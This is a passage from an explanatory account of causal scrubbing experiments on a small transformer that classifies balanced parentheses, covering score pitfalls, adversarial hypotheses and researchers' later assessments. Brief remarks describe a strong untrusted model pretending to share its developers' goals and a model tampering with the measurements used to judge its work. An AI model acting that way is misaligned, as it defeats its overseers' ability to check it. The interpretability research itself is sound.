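Chan and colleagues defined an adjusted open proportion to allow for this. For a query position q in a string of n parentheses, the prefix is positions 1 to q − 1, and the suffix is positions q to n. Let b be the share of attention that head 0.0 gives to the prefix, and let p_prefix and p_suffix be the proportions of open parentheses in the two parts. Then

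p_adj = b · p_prefix + (1 − b) · p_suffix

Here p_suffix is just the old p_q. The adjusted horizon test asks whether p_adj ≤ 0.5 at every position.

Chan and colleagues estimated b from the attention pattern for each combination of q and n. It doesn't depend on which parentheses are in the string. They also relied on two facts about it:

- At position 1, b is zero, because there is no prefix.
- At every later position, b < (q − 1)/n. The prefix gets less than its proportional share of the attention, so each position in the suffix gets more than each position in the prefix.

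The string `((()`, which supplied position 3 in the example above, shows the effect. Its prefix is `((`, with p_prefix = 1, and its suffix is `()`, with p_suffix = 0.5. It passes the plain horizon test at position 3. Now suppose that b is 0.2, an invented value that satisfies the limit of 2/4. Then

p_adj = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The string fails the adjusted test at position 3. The later layers receive a proportion above 0.5 from head 0.0, just as they would if the suffix contained too many open parentheses. Experiment 3a allows this draw for a balanced reference, so it can cause a false alarm.

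Attention to the prefix can also hide a real failure. The last parenthesis of `())))))(` is open, so p_suffix is 1 at position 8 and the string fails the plain test there. Only one of the seven parentheses in the prefix is open. If b were 0.7 (again an invented value, but below the limit of 7/8), p_adj would be 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, and the string would pass.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in the data. They compared head 2.1's attribution score for each string with the maximum value of p_i in the string. Many strings that end in an open parenthesis have a maximum p_i of 1, yet head 2.1 gave no clear signal that they were unbalanced. These strings often had many more close than open parentheses. The scores were much more clearly related to the maximum value of p_adj. This explains some of head 2.1's mistakes on strings that fail both tests.

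### Why the adjusted algorithm is still correct

The adjusted test gives the wrong answer about the nesting depth of some strings, but Chan and colleagues proved that an algorithm using it still classifies those strings correctly if it keeps the count test.

The count test itself doesn't change. It uses only position 1, where b is zero and p_adj equals p_1. For any later position q, the proportion for the whole string is also a weighted average of the prefix and the suffix:

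p_1 = ((q − 1)/n) · p_prefix + (1 − (q − 1)/n) · p_suffix

Subtracting this from the definition of p_adj gives

p_adj − p_1 = ((q − 1)/n − b) · (p_suffix − p_prefix)

The first factor is positive, because b < (q − 1)/n. So p_adj is greater than p_1 exactly when p_suffix is greater than p_prefix.

Now take a string with equal counts, so that p_1 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is a weighted average of p_prefix and p_suffix, p_suffix is greater than p_prefix exactly when p_suffix is greater than 0.5. It follows that

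p_adj > 0.5 exactly when p_suffix > 0.5

The plain and adjusted horizon tests therefore agree at every position of every string with equal numbers of open and close parentheses. They can disagree when the numbers are unequal, but the count test rejects those strings, so the full algorithm still classifies every string correctly.

The proof holds for any values of b within the limits, so it doesn't show that the estimates of b are accurate. It does suggest why training might have left the imperfect attention pattern in place, since in principle the pattern doesn't make a network with a separate count test any less accurate.

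There is a cost in precision, though. For strings with equal counts, a little more algebra gives

p_adj − 0.5 = (1 − bn/(q − 1)) · (p_suffix − 0.5)

The adjusted proportion is always on the correct side of 0.5, but closer to it. With b = 0.2 at position 5 of a string of length 8, the factor is 0.6. If 3/4 of the suffix is open, the adjusted proportion is 0.65 instead of 0.75. The MLPs then have a smaller margin for distinguishing a fail from a pass, which is already difficult in long strings.

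The formula for p_adj − p_1 also shows which strings can give different results on the two tests. If a string passes the plain test at some position but fails the adjusted one there, then p_suffix is below p_adj. The prefix must therefore have a higher proportion of open parentheses than the suffix, which puts p_1 above p_adj and so above 0.5, meaning that the string has more open than close parentheses. By the same reasoning, a string that fails the plain test at some position but passes the adjusted one there has more close than open parentheses.

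### The effect on the scores

Experiment 3b repeats 3a with the adjusted horizon test in place of the plain one. Chan and colleagues also tried the adjusted test in 1b, where head 2.1's input comes from a single string.

| Experiment | Strings supplying head 2.1 | Horizon test | Average loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | one | plain | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
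| 1b, adjusted | one | adjusted | 0.33 | 92% | not reported |
| 3a | one per position | plain | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | one per position | adjusted | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |

The loss in 3b is 0.29 nats lower than in 3a, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Redwood Research's main write-up gives a figure of 84% for this part of the explanation, which matches 3b. That figure alone doesn't show that the simpler version scored 77%.

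The improvement was specifically on balanced references, which fits the false-alarm explanation. A string like `((()` can supply position 3 for a balanced reference in 3a, but not in 3b if its adjusted proportion at that position is above 0.5. Removing such strings leaves fewer positions that pass the hypothesis's test but still make head 2.1 signal a failure.

The adjusted test improved the attribution scores by accounting for strings like `())))))(`, whose failures head 2.1 misses. Chan and colleagues point out that the lower loss here comes mainly from the opposite kind of error, at positions that often don't have the highest proportion in their string and so don't appear in the attribution score comparison.

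It also explains why the adjusted test didn't help in 1b. When the reference is balanced, 1b already requires head 2.1's string to pass the plain test at every position, including position 1. That string can't have more open than close parentheses, so it can't contain the false alarms that the adjusted test removes.

The adjusted test could still have helped 1b a little with missed failures. If the reference has equal counts and an open start but fails the horizon test, heads 1.0 and 2.0 receive strings that pass the start-open count test, so rejection depends almost entirely on head 2.1. Under the plain test, head 2.1 could receive `())))))(`, which it may well treat as a pass, but the adjusted test rules that string out.

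Chan and colleagues were somewhat surprised that this didn't lower the loss, and suggested that such references are too rare to affect the average. If each unbalanced string consists of 40 parentheses chosen by coin flip, only about 4% of references are of this kind. The rise from 0.30 to 0.33 is within the noise.

The adjustment closes slightly less than half the gap between 3a and 1b. If the loss on unbalanced references stayed at about 0.04 nats, the loss on balanced ones was still about 2.5, well above the 1.35 that a constant guess would give. So head 2.1 must, at least some of the time, depend on more than whether each position passes the adjusted check.

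Part of the remaining error may come from the adjustment, which uses one number to describe how head 0.0 divides its attention between the prefix and the suffix, and treats the attention within each part as even. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating the attention at every position separately. This would reproduce the model's imperfect heuristics more closely and might help predict which strings it misclassifies, but the explanation would be harder to understand.

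Other parts of the network could also cause false alarms. The input to head 2.1 includes the output of the layer 1 attention heads, which can bring in information from anywhere in the string, but p_adj describes only head 0.0. Experiments 3a and 3b keep all these contributions together at each position, so they can't show which component is responsible. Chan and colleagues call their explanation of head 2.1's input especially vague. They tried to make it more specific in experiments 3c and 3d and got better scores, but they didn't trust them.

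## Scores that rise for the wrong reason

Experiment 3a takes head 2.1's whole input at each position from one string. Chan and colleagues then tried to make this part of the hypothesis more specific by splitting the input into its terms. Just before layer 2, the residual stream at a position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of attention layer 0, attention layer 1, MLP 0 and MLP 1. In Redwood's account, only attention layer 0 and the two MLPs help with the horizon test, so the embedding and the output of attention layer 1 can come from any string.

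Adding detail usually raises the loss, but here it lowered it:

| Experiment | Terms that must agree on the horizon test at the position | Terms that can come from any string | Average loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | all five, from one string | none | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3d | attention 0, MLP 0 and MLP 1, from one string | embedding and attention 1, from one string | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
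| 3c | attention 0, MLP 0 and MLP 1, from three separate strings | embedding and attention 1, from one string | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |

All three experiments use the plain horizon test and make new draws for every position. The gap between 3a and 3c is more than three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. Experiment 3d is about two standard errors from 3a and slightly less than that from 3c.

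The loss in 3c is almost the same as the 0.68 in experiment 3b, which replaced the plain horizon test with a feature closer to what the network computes. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either change.

But 3c can't be more accurate than 3a. Under the hypothesis in 3c, the three terms can come from different strings that agree on the horizon test, so they can also come from the same string. The embedding and attention 1 can come from any string, including that one. Every swap in 3a is therefore also allowed under the hypothesis in 3c, and the loss of 0.97 is evidence against both.

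### How separate draws dilute a signal

Chan and colleagues think drawing the terms from separate strings is sometimes enough to "wash out" the signal behind the false alarms in 3a. Terms from the same string all contribute to that signal together, whereas a term with a false signal is usually combined with terms without one if they come from different strings.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose two terms each contribute +1 on half the strings and −1 on the other half, and always match on any given string. If both come from the same string, their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If they come from separate strings, the sum is +2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the variance is only 2. The general formula is

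Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Independent draws leave the variances of the two terms unchanged and set their covariance to zero, which lowers the total variance only if the covariance was positive. If the terms normally cancel each other, independent draws make the sum more variable and should usually increase the loss. The lower loss in 3c therefore suggests that the stray signals in the different terms tend to push the sum in the same direction.

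The effect on head 2.1 can be large. Suppose 2% of the permitted strings carry a false signal of 3 units, split equally among three terms, and head 2.1 raises an alarm at 2 units or more. These numbers are invented. With one string per position, the chance of a false alarm over 40 positions is about 55%, as before. With a separate string for each term, at least two of the three draws have to carry the signal:

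3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The chance over 40 positions is then about 5%. The network and the average amount of false signal haven't changed. The real improvement was much smaller, perhaps because the signal is less evenly spread, or because one term is often enough to cause an alarm.

In 3d, the embedding and attention 1 come from an unrestricted string, which will often fail the horizon test at the position. If these terms carried a strong failure signal on their own, the loss on balanced references should have risen. The average loss fell instead, which fits the idea that their signal usually matters only in combination with the other terms.

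Chan and colleagues also tried a version of 3d that took attention 1's output at every position from the same random string. This gave a higher loss than drawing the output separately for each position. The reason may be similar. Head 2.1 averages over positions, so independent errors partly cancel, while errors from one string can reinforce each other. If they had run only this version, they would have changed two things at once relative to 3a, and the harm from one change could have hidden the gain from the other.

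Redwood Research describes the same problem in a toy model where one neuron represents two variables, so that each adds noise to the estimate of the other. A researcher can rewrite the noise e as e/2 + e/2 without changing the model. But if causal scrubbing draws the two halves independently, the variance of the noise falls by half. With k equal pieces, it falls to 1/k of the original. If the loss is the squared error, the part due to noise falls by the same factor, so a researcher could make it as small as they liked by splitting the noise into more pieces. That gain could hide a real omission elsewhere in the explanation.

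### Letting an adversary add constraints

Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvements in 3c and 3d weren't legitimate. They built their most complete hypothesis from 3b instead, so these gains don't contribute to its score.

Their proposed remedy lets an adversary require certain terms to come from the same string, provided the original hypothesis permits it. For 3c and 3d, the adversary would require all five terms at each position to come from one string that agrees on the horizon test. Both experiments would then become 3a, and the score would return to 77%.

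This is also a reason to draw inputs separately by default. Redwood Research wanted either side in such a contest to be able to ask for terms to be drawn together, so the contest starts with separate draws and each side adds the correlations it thinks matter.

To make this work for any pair of hypotheses, Redwood defines a joined hypothesis, join(h₁, h₂), which allows a swap only if both h₁ and h₂ allow it. When the two graphs have the same shape, this is equivalent to giving each node the pair of features that h₁ and h₂ assign to it. Suppose h₁ assigns the equal-count test to head 2.0 and h₂ assigns it the first parenthesis. Under the joined hypothesis, any string swapped in for head 2.0 must match the reference on both features. This is stricter than the start-open count test, which treats all failing strings as interchangeable, whether they fail because of their counts, their first parenthesis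 or both.

If h₁ is right, none of the swaps it permits should affect the score, so forbidding some of them shouldn't either. A large change in the score in either direction means h₁ has left something out. Redwood Research hoped this process would force a hypothesis to include every mechanism that matters for the behaviour, because an adversary could expose any omission.

In the discussion of *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one of the method's inventors reached the same idea by a different route. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making as many swaps as the hypothesis permits, but a researcher could equally well choose the permitted set of swaps that gives the hypothesis its worst score. As far as the inventor could tell, this is the same as letting an adversary choose h₂ and then testing the join.

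A harsher test would replace every string in a class with the one that does the most damage. In 3a, when the string at position 3 has to pass, an adversary could always use `((()`, which may cause a false alarm there. If it does, that one string could ruin the result on almost every balanced reference of suitable length. One permitted string out of thousands could make 3b fail too. Such a test would find flaws quickly, but it wouldn't be a good measure of how close an imperfect hypothesis is to the truth.

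*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary in a similar way, but removes parts of a network instead of swapping activations. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. An earlier version of the technique checked this by removing random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces, in whole or in part. Bushnaq and colleagues instead searched for the combinations that did the most damage, and trained the pieces so that the model's behaviour survived even those. They made this change because a random sample can easily miss a harmful combination, which is also true in causal scrubbing.

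The adversarial approach to causal scrubbing remained a proposal with several gaps. The most serious is that nobody knows how to combine two hypotheses that depend on incompatible rewrites of the model. Redwood Research credits most of the adversarial idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

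Redwood also had no settled way to reward specificity, and an adversary can find faults more easily in a detailed hypothesis than in a vague one. Redwood tentatively suggested limiting how much each hypothesis could reduce the entropy, or randomness, of the inputs. Every requirement that two strings agree would count toward this limit.

Even if this worked, each round could add another correlation to the explanation until no person could follow it. Redwood thought this might be acceptable if other programs or AI systems used the explanation, but it would defeat the purpose of a project like the parenthesis classifier, which aimed for an algorithm that a person could follow.

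Redwood suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and that the problem is probably NP-hard. It had hoped that causal scrubbing could work like a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It came to see an explanation as more like an argument that looks sound until someone raises a consideration it omitted.

### Gains that cancel losses

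A false hypothesis can also get a perfect score if scrubbing makes the model worse on some inputs and better on others. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* calls this cancellation and demonstrates it with small hand-built programs. Because the researchers wrote the programs, they knew which hypotheses were wrong.

The simplest program receives two bits and should return their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It returns the first bit instead. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit fixed and draws the first at random.

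| Input | Correct answer | Program's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, even though the hypothesis specifies the wrong bit. A test with 10,000 draws gave 0.51, probably because of sampling noise. The researchers count the unchanged error as 100% of the loss recovered. The percentage is strictly undefined, because random labels also give an error of 0.5 and the formula would divide zero by zero.

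Their other example avoids this problem. A program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2 to the total. Its error is always 2, compared with an average of 6 for random labels. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number with a random draw leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the extra 2 and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

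An adversary could expose the mistake in the XOR example by adding a feature that records whether both bits are 1. The joined hypothesis still permits swaps between 00 and 10, but no longer between 01 and 11. The program gets 01 and 11 wrong, and swapping them had halved their errors, so without swaps those errors return to 1. The errors on 00 and 10 stay at 0.5 because the swaps that raised them are still allowed. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

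Redwood Research gives an example in which the scrubbed model does much better than the original. A model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard, with these rewards:

| Round | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

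The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, which earns 0.5 points on average, and to answer "I don't know" in hard ones. This averages 0.25 points per round.

The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess in an easy round and the correct answer in a hard one. When the reference is a hard round whose answer is 1, half the permitted replacements are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer half the time and never gives a wrong one, so it averages 5 points. In easy rounds, half the guesses become "I don't know", so the average falls to 0.25. The overall average is about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the original score. If the score with shuffled outputs is set as 0%, this hypothesis would recover about 273% of the performance.

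The extra points come from the hypothesis, which contains the correct answers. The sampling procedure uses those answers to choose replacements for a model that doesn't have them. If an adversary requires each replacement to come from the same kind of round, the advantage disappears and the average returns to 0.25.

### Why a nearly perfect classifier is safer

All three of these models make mistakes or abstain, so scrubbing can improve them. The parenthesis classifier has almost no room for improvement, since gains on some strings can offset at most 0.0003 nats of the increase in average loss from the others. For the same reason, a hypothesis can raise its score only slightly by supplying correct answers that the classifier lacks.

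Redwood left out the adversarial strings, which helps here because including them would have given a wrong hypothesis more chances to improve some answers while damaging others.

A low intact loss gives no similar protection against dilution. In 3c, separate draws reversed some of the increase in loss caused by a partly wrong hypothesis, but didn't improve on the intact classifier. The loss in 3a was 0.97 nats, which left plenty of room for this reduction.

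*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends being careful with models that perform badly on the task, and looking at the loss on individual inputs as well as the average. In the XOR example, this would show that scrubbing had changed the error on every input by half a point. In the addition example, it would show errors of 0 and 4 where the program always had an error of 2.

For models that make many mistakes, this requires several scrubbed runs with the same reference, since a single run may be an unusually good or bad draw. Redwood's 2,000 runs could cover 100 references with 20 draws each. With the parenthesis classifier, even a single run is informative, because a high scrubbed loss almost always means a swap raised it. But looking at 3c string by string wouldn't show that its average was too low. That requires comparing it with 3a, where the same terms come from one string.

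### Disagreements with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction can catch some false hypotheses that causal scrubbing misses, because its swaps, called interchange interventions, include ones that should change the network's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as two popular ways to test causal claims about a network.

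A researcher could run the parenthesis classifier on `(())` but take the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from `()))`. They would make the same change in the hand-written algorithm by replacing a pass on the start-open count test with a fail. The algorithm then outputs "unbalanced", and the classifier should too. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap in experiment 1b, because one string passes the test and the other fails it.

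Neither causal scrubbing nor interchange intervention is stricter in every case. An interchange test that compares answers input by input would reject the false XOR hypothesis, because the program and the proposed explanation disagree on 01 and 10 even without an intervention. It can also reject an interpretation in which every node stores a copy of everything it receives. Causal scrubbing gives this interpretation a perfect score because the interpretation permits no real swaps. Under interchange interventions, different nodes would hold copies of different strings, and the interpretation would have to predict how the network combines them.

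Causal scrubbing can reject explanations that pass interchange tests, because it gives each path through the network its own copy of the input. When an ordinary interchange intervention replaces head 0.0's output at position 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 both receive the new value. In experiment 2a, each of them can receive a value from a different string, along with an embedding from yet another string. The network might fail on such a mixture even if the explanation correctly predicts the result of every interchange.

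It isn't clear how often this matters in trained networks. In the discussion of Redwood Research's main write-up, a researcher who had compared the methods thought the disagreements might make little difference to which hypotheses pass, but was very unsure how serious or widespread they were.

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* classifies causal scrubbing as a form of ablation. Causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap, and never intervenes on the algorithm. The paper therefore represents the procedure with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether scrubbing has occurred. In this description, a successful test shows that the behaviour survives scrubbing, but not that any part of the network corresponds to a particular step of the algorithm.

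That is a fair description of a single score, but researchers can also learn by comparing scores. For example, the lower loss in 1b favoured the start-open count test over the plain equal-count test.

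## Judging the full explanation

Experiment 4 combines the two most detailed accounts that Chan and colleagues trusted. For heads 1.0 and 2.0, it uses the account from experiment 2b, in which only the first parenthesis and the predicted part of head 0.0's output matter. For head 2.1, it uses the account from experiment 3b, in which all that matters about each position is whether it passes the adjusted horizon test.

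A single prediction can now combine pieces of computation from 51 separately drawn strings. Redwood Research counts four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one for each position), and one shared by all the remaining terms. Even when the reference string is balanced, all 51 could be unbalanced, because each has to meet only the condition for its own piece.

The scrubbed model had an average loss of 1.22 nats, which is 72% of the loss recovered. The full results are:

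| Experiment | What the hypothesis specifies | Average loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 0b | Nothing (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, with the start-open count test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
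| 2a | As 1b, with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | As 2a, with the formula φ for head 0.0 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, with head 2.1's input split by position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with the adjusted horizon test | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | As 3a, with three terms at each position drawn separately | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% | 87% |
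| 3d | As 3a, with those three terms drawn together | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

The published 88% for 2a is a point higher than its loss implies, but the other percentages match their losses.

The 82% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the errors probably fall mostly on balanced strings. Chan and colleagues don't break down experiment 4 by label, but in experiment 3a nearly all the loss came from balanced references. If the same is true in experiment 4, balanced references make up 26% of runs but account for nearly all of the 18% that give a wrong answer. The scrubbed model would then reject about 69% of balanced strings.

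### Do the losses add up?

Chan and colleagues remark that the loss in experiment 4 is roughly the sum of the losses in the two experiments it combines. The arithmetic is right, since 0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21. But 2b and 3b both build on 1b, so each already includes its loss of 0.30 nats, and the simple sum counts that loss twice. Adding only the extra losses gives

0.30 + (0.53 − 0.30) + (0.68 − 0.30) = 0.91

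The actual loss is 0.31 nats higher. That is about three standard errors, allowing for the noise in all four measurements, so the two halves of the explanation probably raise the loss more together than their separate scores suggest.

Log loss can produce this effect even if the two halves fail for unrelated reasons. Let m be the logit in favour of the right answer, so that the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). An intact loss of 0.0003 corresponds to an m of about 8. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad swap in either half lowers m by 6. One bad swap then leaves m at 2 and gives a loss of 0.13 nats, while a bad swap in both halves leaves m at −4 and gives a loss of 4.02 nats. With these numbers, both halves would need to have bad swaps in only about 8% of runs to account for the whole 0.31.

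The accuracy figures fit this account. The error rate is 9% in 1b, 13% in 2b and 12% in 3b, so adding the extra errors in 2b and 3b to the 1b rate predicts 16% in experiment 4. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 18%. But the model seems to assign higher probability to its wrong answers in experiment 4 than in 2b or 3b. If wrong answers account for all the loss, their average loss is 4.1 nats in 2b, 5.7 in 3b and 6.8 in experiment 4.

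Fixing a fault in one half of the explanation could lower the loss in experiment 4 by more than it lowers the loss when that half is tested alone, because the fix would also make some of the other half's faults harmless.

### Gaps the authors identified

Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either because it left out paths that carry information or because its features were slightly wrong. Chan and colleagues list three gaps.

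The best candidate for a missing path runs through head 1.1, which may carry information about some horizon failures to head 2.0. Head 1.0 runs in parallel with head 1.1 and can't receive that information, so leaving out this path should affect only head 2.0.

Adding the path to the graph would only partly fix the explanation. If head 2.0 responds to horizon failures, the start-open count test is also the wrong feature for it, even in 1b. A better feature would combine that test with the failures that head 1.1 detects, but someone would first have to work out which failures it detects.

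Chan and colleagues also do not explain how the MLPs turn a proportion into a pass or a fail. In principle, very few neurons could do it. The quantity x = 2p_1 − 1 is zero when the counts are equal. One neuron could become active when x rises above a small threshold, and another when x falls below minus that threshold. The string passes the equal-count test if neither is active. For strings of 40 parentheses with unequal counts, x is at least 0.05 from zero, so a threshold of 0.025 would work. The horizon test needs only the neuron for positive values. The trained MLPs may do something much messier.

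The remaining gap is the idealised attention pattern of head 0.0, which even the adjusted open proportion only approximates.

Including head 1.1 in the explanation should raise the score, but explaining the MLP neurons would probably lower it, as added detail usually does. So a score of 72% doesn't mean that 28% of the work remains, since a researcher could learn much more about this network and end up with a lower score.

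### How the authors read the scores

In 2022, Chan and colleagues described the results as some evidence for their original interpretation. They thought the high-level claims had held up well, at 88% to 93%, and the detailed claims less well, at 72%. They said that small imprecisions had added up as the hypothesis became more specific.

The researchers put more weight on the feedback they got while working. Trying to raise the score led them to discover the adjusted open proportion and the information carried by the END token. They also learned that they couldn't reliably judge how well they understood the model. Some changes they expected to be clear improvements barely affected the loss, while some parts of the model were extremely sensitive to small errors.

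This is a good argument for having a quantitative test, but we can't judge from it whether 72% is good. Redwood Research admitted it was inconsistent in making its rule for permitting swaps as strict as possible while being willing to accept hypotheses that failed to preserve the model's performance. The researchers had no principled way to decide how much failure to tolerate.

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, commented on the main write-up that this was the biggest regret about the research. Shlegeris had believed the scores were easy to interpret, but wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and credited Tao Lin, among others, with pressing the point.

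Shlegeris described the numbers for the parenthesis and induction explanations as "like 20% and 50%", which don't match the published scores. The main write-up gives 72% for the full parenthesis explanation. In induction, a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. A simple hypothesis about this behaviour recovered 35% of the loss, and a refined one recovered 86%. Shlegeris didn't explain where the 20% and 50% came from, so they shouldn't replace the published scores.

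The argument in the comment doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the tests had returned something like 95%, Shlegeris would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. The scores were much lower, so "partially correct" was the better description, which raised the question of how useful a partially correct explanation is. Shlegeris thought the existing explanations might be good enough for AI alignment work, but might also be so incomplete as to be basically useless.

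Incomplete explanations could be very damaging in one of the uses Redwood Research had proposed. Researchers would compare explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted model take similar actions, hoping to detect whether the strong model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. An incomplete explanation of the strong model could omit the computation that would reveal the pretence.

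In a later review, Shlegeris was more negative about interpretability but still thought highly of causal scrubbing. He called it a solid intellectual contribution and its metric the most reasonable one by a large margin. But he described the work's core contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He was glad of that decision and wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

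The review gives three reasons why few people had built on the method. It is moderately annoying to implement. It makes explanations look bad because, Shlegeris thought, they really are unimpressive. And most interpretability researchers weren't focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another researcher in the discussion took this claim to cover only explanations that people can fully understand. On that reading, researchers might still be able to isolate the relevant parts of a large model without describing what those parts do.

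Lawrence Chan, a co-author, agreed with the overall assessment but thought it undersold the follow-up work. Researchers had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. Chan had written a separate implementation to check explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic and on group composition, a more general algebraic task, and found that the modular arithmetic results held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their answers to two public interpretability challenges. Chan also agreed that the method had been adopted slowly partly because it often gave poor scores.

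Their disagreement is fairly small, but Chan's examples matter for interpreting the parenthesis results. If every explanation did badly under causal scrubbing, a score of 72% might only mean that the test is harsh. The modular arithmetic result suggests that a good explanation of a small network can do well. But Chan gives no scores in the comment and doesn't say how specific those hypotheses were. In Redwood's work, the broad claims scored much better than the detailed ones.

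The parenthesis results alone also aren't enough to support Shlegeris's broader conclusion that faithful explanations of large models are out of reach. They show that careful researchers can miss important details even in a tiny network with an easy task. Shlegeris also based his conclusion on Redwood's work with language models, including what he called mediocre results on a circuit that picks out the right name in a sentence.

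### Testing an explanation by using it

In a comment, Shlegeris proposed a way to make progress without settling what the percentages mean. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to search for better explanations, but they would judge the finished explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as producing inputs that fool the model or telling apart different mechanisms the model uses. Shlegeris compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but evaluate largely on other abilities.

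The later review goes further and recommends replacing measures of faithfulness with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge its work. This makes sense for a method meant for large models but is less helpful for the parenthesis classifier, which has no practical purpose. Predicting the classifier's mistakes would be a reasonable substitute for a practical task.

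The hand-written algorithm can't predict the transformer's mistakes by itself, because it is always right. Any such prediction has to come from the proposed implementation, such as the narrow margins that result from averaging or the way head 0.0 spreads its attention. The detailed claims therefore matter in a way that the scores don't reflect. Experiment 1b recovers more loss than experiment 4, but we can't use its hypothesis to predict which strings are difficult.

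Chan and colleagues mentioned that a more accurate hypothesis might be used to predict adversarial strings, but they didn't report trying this. Research on other bracket models gives some idea of what kinds of evidence help such predictions succeed.

### Many attention patterns for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that generate balanced strings with several types of bracket. At each step, the model predicts which bracket can come next. The natural method is to keep a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the most recent unmatched open bracket. Wen and colleagues asked whether training normally produces such patterns.

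They proved that it doesn't have to. Consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Let s(k, q) be the attention score between a key k and a query q in the second layer. Under some mild conditions, the network can predict perfectly at every length only if, for every matching pair of an open bracket o and a close bracket c, and for any two close brackets q and q′ used as queries,

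s(o, q) − s(c, q) = s(o, q′) − s(c, q′)

A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what can come next. If the contributions of the two brackets don't cancel, then when many copies of the same pair are inserted into a string, their contributions will eventually outweigh everything else and make the prediction wrong. For the contributions to cancel whatever the query, the relative weight on the two brackets has to stay the same. With a large enough MLP after the attention layer, this condition is also sufficient.

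Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including completely even attention, where both sides of the equation are zero. That pattern does not reflect the nesting structure, although the network handles nesting perfectly.

Wen and colleagues also found this variety in practice. They trained two-layer models that reached at least 97% accuracy, and the models' attention patterns typically didn't look like a stack. Models that came closer to the balance condition tended to generalise better, and penalising violations of the condition during training improved performance on longer strings.

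These networks generate text, use a causal mask and handle several bracket types, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Redwood's classifier. But Redwood's description of head 0.0 contains a similar cancellation. If the opposing vectors the head writes for open and close parentheses have similar lengths, inserting `()` adds almost nothing to its weighted sum.

The warning against relying on attention patterns affects some of Redwood's claims more than others. Besides attention patterns, the case for head 0.0 uses the vectors that the head writes and the swaps in experiments 2a and 2b. The claim that head 2.1 attends mostly to positions where the horizon test failed has less support, because experiments 3a and 3b test what information the head needs at each position, but not how it distributes its attention. The same swaps could also work on a head that attended evenly and relied on large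 failure signals.

Chan and colleagues studied a single trained classifier, so the explanation may not apply to other networks. The same architecture, trained from a different random starting point, might solve the task differently.

### Predicting the behaviour of 270 classifiers

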